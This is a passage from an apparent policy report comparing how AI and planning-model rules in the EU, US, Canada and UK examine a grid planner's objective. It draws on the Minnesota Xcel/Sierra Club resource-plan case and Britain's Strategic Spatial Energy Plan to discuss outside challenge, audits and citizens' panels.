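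The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) concludes that oversight by an operator cannot repair an inherently flawed system, and calls for institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. This is the right remedy for a misspecified objective, since an operator who sees one output at a time cannot easily find the flaw. The individual measures have less support, because the paper mostly illustrates failures and collects proposals, and it asks for standards and metrics to test whether oversight works. It also concentrates on decisions about individuals, such as benefits or credit. An affected person can trace these decisions to a system more easily than they can trace the failure to build a power line.

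### United States: memorandum M-25-21

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It binds federal agencies, with exceptions for national security systems. It would bind the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest, but it does not bind the grid operator PJM or a private utility such as Duke Energy.

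The stricter duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, safety and critical infrastructure. This definition is broader than the EU's critical-infrastructure entry because the system does not have to be a safety component. A route plan could qualify because of the decision's effect on the grid.

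Some planning tools may fall outside the memorandum because its definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. This exclusion probably covers a hand-built model and its solver. A learned emulator such as GridFM would count as AI. The ministry's arrangement, in which a language model writes the equations, falls between these cases, and an agency could argue that the solver's output, not the language model's, is the principal basis for the decision.

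An agency must test a high-impact system before use, in a way that reflects expected real-world results, and complete an impact assessment. It must also monitor the system, train its operators and provide human oversight that suits the use. People must be able to intervene, someone must be accountable, and the system must have a fail-safe where practicable. The agency must seek feedback from users and the public and, where appropriate, offer people affected by individual decisions a way to appeal. It must stop using a system that does not comply, although its chief AI officer can waive particular requirements.

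The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and expected benefit, and a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system must examine it. The reviewer can then question the objective, but whether she does depends on how the agency describes the benefit. She can confirm "a 4% lower system cost" without learning anything about the valley, but if the stated benefit is affordable and reliable power for every resident, she has to ask for outages by district.

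A later memorandum, M-26-04 of December 2025, adds terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality to contracts for buying language models. Those terms could affect which language model an agency buys to write its planning model, but they do not require a review of the planning objective.

### Canada: the Directive on Automated Decision-Making

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments. The Treasury Board introduced it in 2019 and has since amended it several times. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients, or assessments that feed into those decisions. An administrative decision is one that affects someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a visa or benefit. The directive's scope depends less on the type of software than the AI Act's does, and it includes simple rules-based systems, so optimisation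 software would not be exempt because of its type.

A national plan that compares possible routes probably does not count as a decision about a client. The directive might apply if a department used the same model to decide a company's application to build one of those lines. The directive does not bind the provinces, which control most electricity planning in Canada.

A covered department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire used to assign the system an impact level from I to IV, and publish the results. The level depends on the system's likely effects on matters such as rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, and on how easily those effects can be reversed.

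| Level | Expected impact | Peer review | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none, brief and reversible | Not required | The system may decide alone |
| II | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Required | The system may decide alone |
| III | High, lasting and hard to reverse | Required | A person makes the final decision |
| IV | Very high and irreversible | Required, with more reviewers or publication | A person makes the final decision |

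Since a transmission line can stand for decades, a route decision would probably be at Level III or IV if the directive covered it. The peer reviewers can be specialists from another government institution, a university or a contractor, and the department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes live. It helps that the review comes before the first decision. A good reviewer may well ask why the formula ignores where outages occur, but the directive does not instruct reviewers to compare the objective with the law.

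### United Kingdom: transparency records and the Aqua Book

The UK has no general AI law of this kind, so the two main rules for the ministry's model come from government policy and guidance. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments, and some other public bodies that deal with or provide services to the public, to publish records of tools that significantly influence decisions with a public effect or interact directly with the public. Councils do not have to publish these records, but Leeds City Council's record of Xylo Core shows how informative they can be.

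The record describes what the tool does, why the body uses it, which alternatives it considered, what data the tool uses and how people review its output. The route model would probably need a record. The standard gives a reviewer no new power and sets no threshold for accuracy, but residents and researchers can read the record. They would learn about the valley, and what to object to, only if the ministry described the objective precisely, for example as "minimises total cost and does not consider where outages fall" rather than "finds an efficient network".

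The **Aqua Book**, which the Treasury first published in 2015, is guidance for analysis that informs government decisions. It applies to any such analysis, whether done with a spreadsheet, a solver or a neural network. It followed a Treasury review of government models, carried out after the Department for Transport cancelled the award of the West Coast rail franchise in 2012. The department's errors included using a tool built for another purpose to size a financial guarantee, and treating figures that excluded inflation as if they included it.

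The guidance divides responsibility among three roles. The commissioner asks for the analysis and must make sure it addresses the right question, the analysts produce it, and an assurer outside the analytical team checks that it has had enough scrutiny. The guidance requires both verification and validation, in much the same sense as in the energy agency's case. In the rail case, verification should have caught the treatment of inflation, and validation the use of the wrong tool. Checking should be proportionate to the decision, so a choice of national transmission routes would need a lot of it.

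The Aqua Book comes closest of these rules to requiring an examination of the objective, but it lets the commissioner define the purpose. If the minister asked for "the cheapest network that meets demand", the plan without the valley's line could pass validation because it meets that request. The assurer would need to compare the request with the ministry's legal duties. No outside body enforces the guidance, so it depends on departments to follow it.

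### The ministry's duties compared

In this table, "the ministry" means an EU national ministry, a US or Canadian federal body, or a UK government department, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Does it apply to the route model? | Main duties if it does | Must anyone examine the objective? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Very likely not | Enable people to understand, override and stop the system; document what it optimises | No independent examination, though the provider must record it |
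| AI Act, general duties | Yes, for the language model | Support AI literacy; disclose AI-generated text that no one has reviewed | No |
| M-25-21 | Possibly, depending on what counts as the AI's output | Test, assess impacts, monitor, and let people intervene | Partly, through independent review of the stated purpose and benefit |
| Canada's directive | Probably not for a plan; possibly for a company's application | Publish an impact assessment; peer review; leave the final decision to a person | Partly, if peer reviewers raise it |
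| UK transparency standard | Probably | Publish a record of the tool and how people review it | No, but outsiders can |
| Aqua Book | Yes | Verify and validate the analysis, with an assurer outside the team | Yes, against the commissioner's purpose |

If analysts replaced the language model and wrote every equation by hand, the AI Act and M-25-21 would probably stop applying. The Aqua Book's requirements would stay the same, and the network would still leave out the valley's line. For planning, a rule based on the importance of the decision is therefore better designed than one based on the type of software. A ministry outside the UK can voluntarily follow the same approach by copying the legal purpose word for word into the model's specification and having someone outside the team check the formula against it before the first run.

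## Checks by regulators, challengers and the public

Most of the rules in the last section leave a public body to examine its own objective. Regulators, rival experts, auditors and residents can dispute that objective from outside, but they differ in what they can see and in how planners must respond to their objections.

| Check | Power | Access | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility regulator | Approve, change or reject a plan | Can order new model runs | Depends on others to find many of the faults |
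| Challenger in a regulator's proceeding | File evidence and a rival plan | Can question the utility and see confidential data under set rules | Needs money and modelling skill |
| Public consultation | Comment on a draft | Whatever the planners publish | Often comes after the main choice |
| Auditor | Investigate and recommend | Agency records and staff | Usually cannot change the plan |
| Court | Cancel an unlawful decision | Evidence of how the body decided | Rarely judges whether a plan is a good one |
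| Citizens' panel | Recommend aims or priorities | Briefings from the organisers | The planners can usually ignore it |

### Integrated resource planning in Minnesota

In much of the United States, state commissions regulate the private companies that supply electricity. Many states require these utilities to file an **integrated resource plan**, which forecasts demand over a decade or more and proposes power plants, contracts and energy-saving programmes to meet it. Outside groups can join the proceeding, question the utility and argue for a different plan.

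In Minnesota, state rules set the tests for a utility's plan, so the utility cannot choose its own. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's *Order Approving Plan with Modifications and Establishing Requirements for Future Filings* (2022) lists five: reliable service, low bills, little harm to society and the environment, the ability to adapt to change, and limited exposure to outside risks. A capacity expansion model minimises cost, which is only part of this list. A challenger can therefore accept that a plan is the cheapest and still argue that it fails another test. Challengers can also file their own complete plans, supported by figures, as the environmental group Sierra Club (2021) did in a case about Xcel Energy.

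Xcel supplies electricity in five Midwestern states. It planned to close its coal plants and build a gas plant of about 800 MW at Sherco, one of the coal sites.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 July 2019 | Xcel files its first plan for 2020 to 2034, with the gas plant |
| November 2019 | The commission suspends the timetable and orders more modelling |
| By 18 December 2019 | A judge holds five public hearings and summarises the comments |
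| 30 June 2020 | Xcel files a second plan, using new software, and keeps the gas plant |
| February 2021 | Challengers file their own model runs |
| 25 June 2021 | Xcel files a third plan, without the gas plant |
| January and February 2022 | The commission meets to consider the case |
| 15 April 2022 | The commission issues its order |

Challengers get much of their material from information requests, which are written questions to the utility. The state's Department of Commerce sent Xcel its first 11 requests the day after the filing, according to the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's index of the case. Sierra Club's requests were numbered up to at least 190.

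Some of the answers concerned Xcel's contracts to buy power from other companies. The model assumed that Xcel would renew none of them, although in the previous ten years it had renewed the contract or bought the project at four of six wind farms. Sierra Club calculated that this assumption overstated the need for new peak capacity by about 2,000 MW. By Sierra Club's own argument, that figure is too high, because it counts every expiring contract and the group asked Xcel to assume it would renew only a reasonable share.

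### Sierra Club's re-run of Xcel's model

Xcel based its second plan on 15 scenarios with different closing dates for its coal and nuclear plants. It included the gas plant in all of them, so comparing the scenarios could not show whether customers would be better off without it. Xcel said it did this because a 2017 state law provided for the plant. Sierra Club replied that the law did not exempt Xcel from showing that the plant was needed.

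Sierra Club hired consultants to run the same software, EnCompass, with different assumptions. These were the main changes:

| Assumption | Xcel | Sierra Club's consultants |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plant at Sherco | Fixed in 2027 | Optional, except in comparison runs |
| Smallest solar project | 500 MW | 20 MW |
| Smallest wind project | 750 MW | 80 MW |
| Smallest battery | 321 MW | 20 MW |
| Solar farms with batteries | Swapped into a finished plan | Available throughout the search |
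| Technology cost data | 2019 edition | 2020 edition |
| Battery life | 10 years | 15 and 20 years |

The minimum sizes matter because when a plan needs 100 MW of storage, the model must select either 321 MW or a different resource. Sierra Club pointed out that 321 MW was larger than any battery then operating in the world.

Once the gas plant was optional, the solver never added it. Sierra Club estimated that building it would add $200 million in costs. The group's full plan was $2.2 billion cheaper than Xcel's, but it also included more rooftop and community solar, lower connection costs and an earlier closing date for the Monticello nuclear plant, so the $200 million is the better estimate of the gas plant's effect on cost. A separate engineering review by the consultancy Telos Energy found that the plant would not make Xcel's system more reliable.

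Sierra Club opposed new gas plants, so its assumptions deserve as much suspicion as Xcel's. But some of its corrections went against its own case. For example, Xcel had applied a tax credit to the whole cost of solar projects instead of only the capital cost, and fixing this made solar slightly more expensive. The consultants also re-ran Xcel's preferred plan in their newer version of EnCompass, and the change of version alone altered the plan and added a 321 MW battery. Without that step, they could have mistaken an effect of the software for an effect of their assumptions.

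Other teams reached the same conclusion about the gas plant. Four clean-energy groups found it unnecessary in their own EnCompass runs, according to Clean Grid Alliance's *New alternate Xcel Energy plan removes gas power plant, adds clean renewable* (2021). The Department of Commerce, which has no stake in selling or opposing gas plants, used Strategist, Xcel's earlier software, and Sierra Club reports that the department's results also showed no need for the plant. This is fairly strong evidence, although the teams used much of the same Xcel data and could have shared its errors.

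All the EnCompass runs minimised cost, so the dispute over the gas plant was mainly about a constraint and the options available to the solver. The case shows that challengers can find an unjustified constraint. It is weaker evidence that they would find an aim missing from the objective, because re-running the model with the same objective would not reveal the omission.

### The commission's order

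Xcel's third plan replaced the large gas plant with two smaller ones of 400 MW each. It also proposed new lines to connect wind and solar farms to the grid at the closing coal sites. These lines gave Xcel another reason to change its plan. Xcel Energy's *2020-2034 Upper Midwest Resource Plan* (2021) estimated that connecting would cost under $140 per kilowatt on one line and about $55 on the other, compared with about $500 for wind and $200 for solar through the regional queue.

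The re-runs were therefore probably not the only cause. But the Minnesota Public Utilities Commission wrote that Xcel had designed each new plan partly to address concerns about the previous one, and that even Xcel had concluded that the record no longer supported the large plant. The commission found no basis for charging Minnesota customers for the plant.

Challengers then noticed that Xcel had made the two smaller gas plants fixed inputs to its model, as it had done with the large one. Xcel, the clean-energy groups and three unions agreed to propose postponing the decision, and the commission approved neither plant. The commission found that Xcel would probably need up to 800 MW of on-demand power between 2027 and 2029, but it did not specify the technology. Before choosing one, Xcel must model storage and renewables again and correct how it treats wind variability and trade with neighbouring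 grids.

The commission rejected some of the challengers' arguments. It let Xcel continue to seek a ten-year extension for Monticello, although Sierra Club's modelling had supported closing the plant in 2030. It also approved closing the last two coal units by 2030, over the objections of large industrial customers, because closing them was cost-effective in several different scenarios.

Part of the order dealt with matters outside the cost formula, including the effects of closures on workers and host towns. Residents of a place like the hypothetical mountain valley would have their best chance on these matters, because they could argue from the state's own tests without first persuading the utility to change its formula.

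Xcel's next plan followed a similar course. Clean Energy Organizations (2024), the same coalition, estimated that planning as if Xcel were cut off from its neighbours would cost $4 billion to $5 billion by 2050. The commission approved a settlement in February 2025. It included one new gas plant, down from the six Xcel first proposed, according to Fresh Energy's *Regulators approve more renewables in Xcel Energy’s final long-range plan*. Fresh Energy belongs to the coalition and credits its own modelling for the result. The Minnesota Public Utilities Commission's summary confirms that there is one new plant, and that Xcel must still prove the need for it before building it. Xcel will also extend contracts with two existing gas plants.

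Both cases are good evidence that challengers can change a plan. The savings are less certain. They are differences between model runs, and no one can check them against actual costs because the rejected plans won't be built.

### Britain's Strategic Spatial Energy Plan

Britain's Strategic Spatial Energy Plan gives outsiders a much smaller part before the main decision. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), a public body, is writing the plan, which will recommend how much generation and storage to build in each zone of Great Britain between 2030 and 2050. The UK, Scottish and Welsh governments commissioned it in October 2024, according to a letter from the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (2025).

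The objective comes from the governments and from NESO's legal duties, which require NESO to promote net zero emissions, efficient and economic networks, and secure supply. Miliband (2025), then energy secretary, approved the method in May 2025. According to NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) FAQs*, the economic model searches for the least-cost system that meets demand, cuts emissions and keeps supply secure. The ministry provides the cost forecasts and the limits on how fast each technology can grow.

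NESO is open about several things the economic model leaves out:

- the cost of balancing supply and demand from moment to moment, which a later network plan will consider
- payments for environmental damage, because NESO has no suitable national data
- the replacement of old wind turbines on existing sites, which varies too much between projects

These omissions can affect which locations the model chooses. Suppose wind farms in two zones cost the same to build, but those in one zone would require expensive replacement of ancient woodland. The model would rate the zones as equal. NESO assesses environmental effects separately, so it could still find the problem, but someone would have to use judgement to weigh it against the costs the model calculates.

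While developing the plan, NESO surveyed more than 9,000 people, held 40 focus groups and set up 14 forums on particular interests. Scottish Renewables' *SR Response* (2026) records that in March 2026 NESO also asked members of an industry working group to comment on themes for the options. NESO denies that any group has had more influence than others, and says it weighs feedback by relevance and supporting evidence. Weighing feedback by evidence could favour a trade association over a village, because the association can afford to produce more of it.

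NESO's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP) External Governance Quarterly Summary* (2026) reports that early in the year NESO cut a long list of options to six. According to its summary for April to June, NESO then revised the six after two rounds of appraisal with advisory groups. The six go to the energy secretary in a confidential report, which the ministry, the regulator Ofgem and the devolved governments also see. The energy secretary picks one, and only that option becomes the draft for public consultation.

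The report was due in summer 2026. In August, NESO still described the choice as a future step, with the consultation to follow in early 2027. By October, a new energy secretary, Miatta Fahnbulleh, was responsible for the decision. Fahnbulleh argued in a speech to the industry, *Building an energy system that delivers for all*, that the public judges the energy system by its bills and not in gigawatts. A plan with the lowest cost overall can still raise bills for some households. NESO expects to finish the plan in autumn 2027 and hopes that the three governments and Ofgem will endorse it.

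Challengers in Minnesota filed rival plans before the commission chose, whereas the public in Britain will comment after the minister has chosen. NESO says only the three governments could change this order. The timing may raise a legal question because NESO has promised to follow the Gunning principles, the courts' tests for a fair consultation, and the first requires the proposal to still be at a formative stage. In a 2014 case about council tax support in Haringey, the UK Supreme Court ruled a consultation unlawful because the council had not told residents about the alternatives it had rejected.

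NESO could reduce the problem by publishing the cost and main effects of the other five options alongside the draft. Residents would then learn what would be lost by choosing this pathway over the others. The timing matters because a separate network plan, due in 2028, will set out where to build transmission lines based on the chosen pathway. NESO will update the pathway every three years, but a new line would be hard to move.

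### Public audits in New York

Auditors usually review a tool after an agency has adopted it. New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, reported in 2023 that New York City's agencies had "incomplete and ad hoc approaches" to governing AI. Three years later, he found that the city had only partly carried out his recommendations, according to City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

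His office also examined four state agencies, including the transport department, from January 2019 to November 2024. Government Technology reports that the auditors called central guidance and oversight inadequate and warned that agencies could use AI irresponsibly.

These audits covered how government agencies manage AI, not utilities or their planning models. Another of DiNapoli's audits, which examined electricity planning but not AI, criticised the state's utility regulator and its energy research authority for relying on outdated forecasts and not being open about costs, according to E&E News' *New York comptroller finds flaws with climate law implementation*. The state's Department of Public Service did not respond to the draft until 1 July, the same day officials admitted that the state would miss its target of 70% renewable electricity.

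An auditor can get records that residents cannot, and can return to see whether anything has changed. But in three years an agency can sign contracts based on a faulty plan. An audit would protect the public better if it took place before adoption and compared the model's formula with the law, as well as checking whether the agency had an AI policy.

### Approval before use

Machen (2025), in *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, accepts that AI could speed up climate policy but warns that its record in other fields shows a risk of widening inequality or weakening democratic engagement. Ben Green proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, as well as provide evidence that reviewers can do their job. The public or its representatives would then review the agency's case and approve or reject it before the agency could adopt the tool.

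Britain's energy plan partly does this, since a minister approved the method before NESO produced the options. But the minister's department supplies many of the inputs and the minister also picks the winning option, so the process is less independent than Green proposes.

Approving a tool in advance also cannot catch faults in how it is later used. In the Xcel case, EnCompass was a reasonable tool, and Sierra Club welcomed the switch to it. The fault was in how Xcel set up particular runs. A public body therefore needs to apply Green's test when it adopts a tool and let outsiders challenge each important plan it makes with the tool.

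### Open models and independent replication

Supporters of open models want public bodies to publish the code and data behind a plan so that anyone can repeat the calculation. The Xcel case suggests that access matters more than full openness. The software was commercial and some of the data was secret, yet challengers could repeat the runs because the commission's rules gave them access. A body that published all its code could still prevent replication by withholding the cost data.

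When only a few experts have access, everyone else depends on them. The public version of Sierra Club's filing lets residents read its argument but redacts its estimate of how much money customers would lose if the gas plant closed by 2040.

NESO publishes a list of its data sources and marks those it will release later. It withholds some data for commercial, licensing or security reasons. Where secrecy is justified, a planning body could publish a second version of the model with rounded or average costs and report whether the recommended plan changes. If the plan stays the same, outsiders can test most of the reasoning without the secret figures. If it changes, the recommendation depends on figures the public cannot check, and an independent expert should examine them.

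### Citizens' panels on objectives

A re-run tests whether a plan achieves its stated aims, but it doesn't show which aims deserve the most weight. A citizens' panel can help planners judge that. The organisers choose residents by lot so that the group resembles the population, give them time to question experts, and ask for recommendations. Texas utilities did something similar with their customers for resource plans in the late 1990s. After a weekend of discussion, more of the customers were willing to pay extra for renewable energy than before.

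For the invented energy region, a panel could consider how much extra everyone should pay to protect the mountain valley from long outages. It would need to meet before the analysts run the search, because a panel that sees only the finished plan will probably discuss just small changes to it. The analysts could then turn the panel's answer into a limit or a price and publish the two together, so that members could check whether the formula matched what they meant.

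Panels have two main weaknesses. The organisers choose the experts and the questions, and members will not ask about the valley if they never hear about it. Planners can also ignore the panel's recommendations. Requiring planners to reply to each recommendation in writing would give a regulator or court a written record to examine, though planners would still be free to disagree.

Expert challengers and resident panels would do different jobs. Residents do not need to understand a solver to say that a two-day blackout in one valley is worse than a short one everywhere, but a panel could not have found the fixed gas plant in Xcel's scenarios. There are reasonable concerns about both groups. Some supporters of expert challenge doubt that ordinary residents can judge a power system, while supporters of panels distrust experts who share the planners' assumptions.

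### Delay, cost, secrecy and unequal resources

Outside challenge can take a long time, but a regulator can let widely supported projects proceed and reserve the long review for the disputed ones. Xcel's case lasted more than two and a half years, longer than the two-year interval at which Clean Grid Alliance notes Minnesota utilities must file plans. Some of that time went on Xcel's own changes to its software and forecasts. While the case continued, the commission separately approved several wind and solar projects, including 720 MW of refurbished wind capacity in December 2020. Britain's plan has also been delayed, without any public challenge to rival options. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Strategic Spatial Energy Plan (SSEP)* (2025) attributes the delay to the need to add updated cost and demand data.

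Cost is a weaker objection for large plans. A re-run costing $1 million would pay for itself on average if it had at least a 1 in 200 chance of leading to a saving of $200 million, the size of the Sierra Club's estimate for the gas plant. The same re-run would make no sense for a house extension, where a second officer's reading is enough.

Confidentiality can be necessary, since a utility that reveals what it expects to pay may get worse bids, and a map of weak points in the grid could help an attacker. These risks justify controlled access but not hiding the objective, because a formula such as C = B + R + V × U reveals no supplier's price.

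The most serious objection is that well-funded groups will dominate. Dozens of organisations commented on Xcel's plan, but only the Department of Commerce, Sierra Club, the clean-energy coalition and a consumer group offered complete plans of their own. Commenters' figures also need checking. Clean Grid Alliance called the Sherco project a $2 billion plant, while Sierra Club quoted Xcel's capital cost of $837 million. The two figures may cover different things, but the Alliance did not explain its figure.

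The utility has interests too, so excluding challengers would not make the process neutral. The Department of Commerce noted that a regulated utility expects to earn a return on what it owns, and so may lack the usual incentive to seek the lowest price. The department also found that small increases in the assumed cost of solar power greatly reduced the amount of solar in the cheapest plan. A utility that prefers gas or a challenger that sells solar panels can therefore influence the plan by choosing a cost assumption that suits it.

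A publicly funded expert with no stake in the outcome is the best protection against both, and the department partly filled that role in Minnesota. Regulators could also reserve some model runs for people who cannot afford their own. The valley's residents could then ask what it would cost to limit their outages to 600 MWh a year, and the utility would have to run the case and publish the answer before the hearing.
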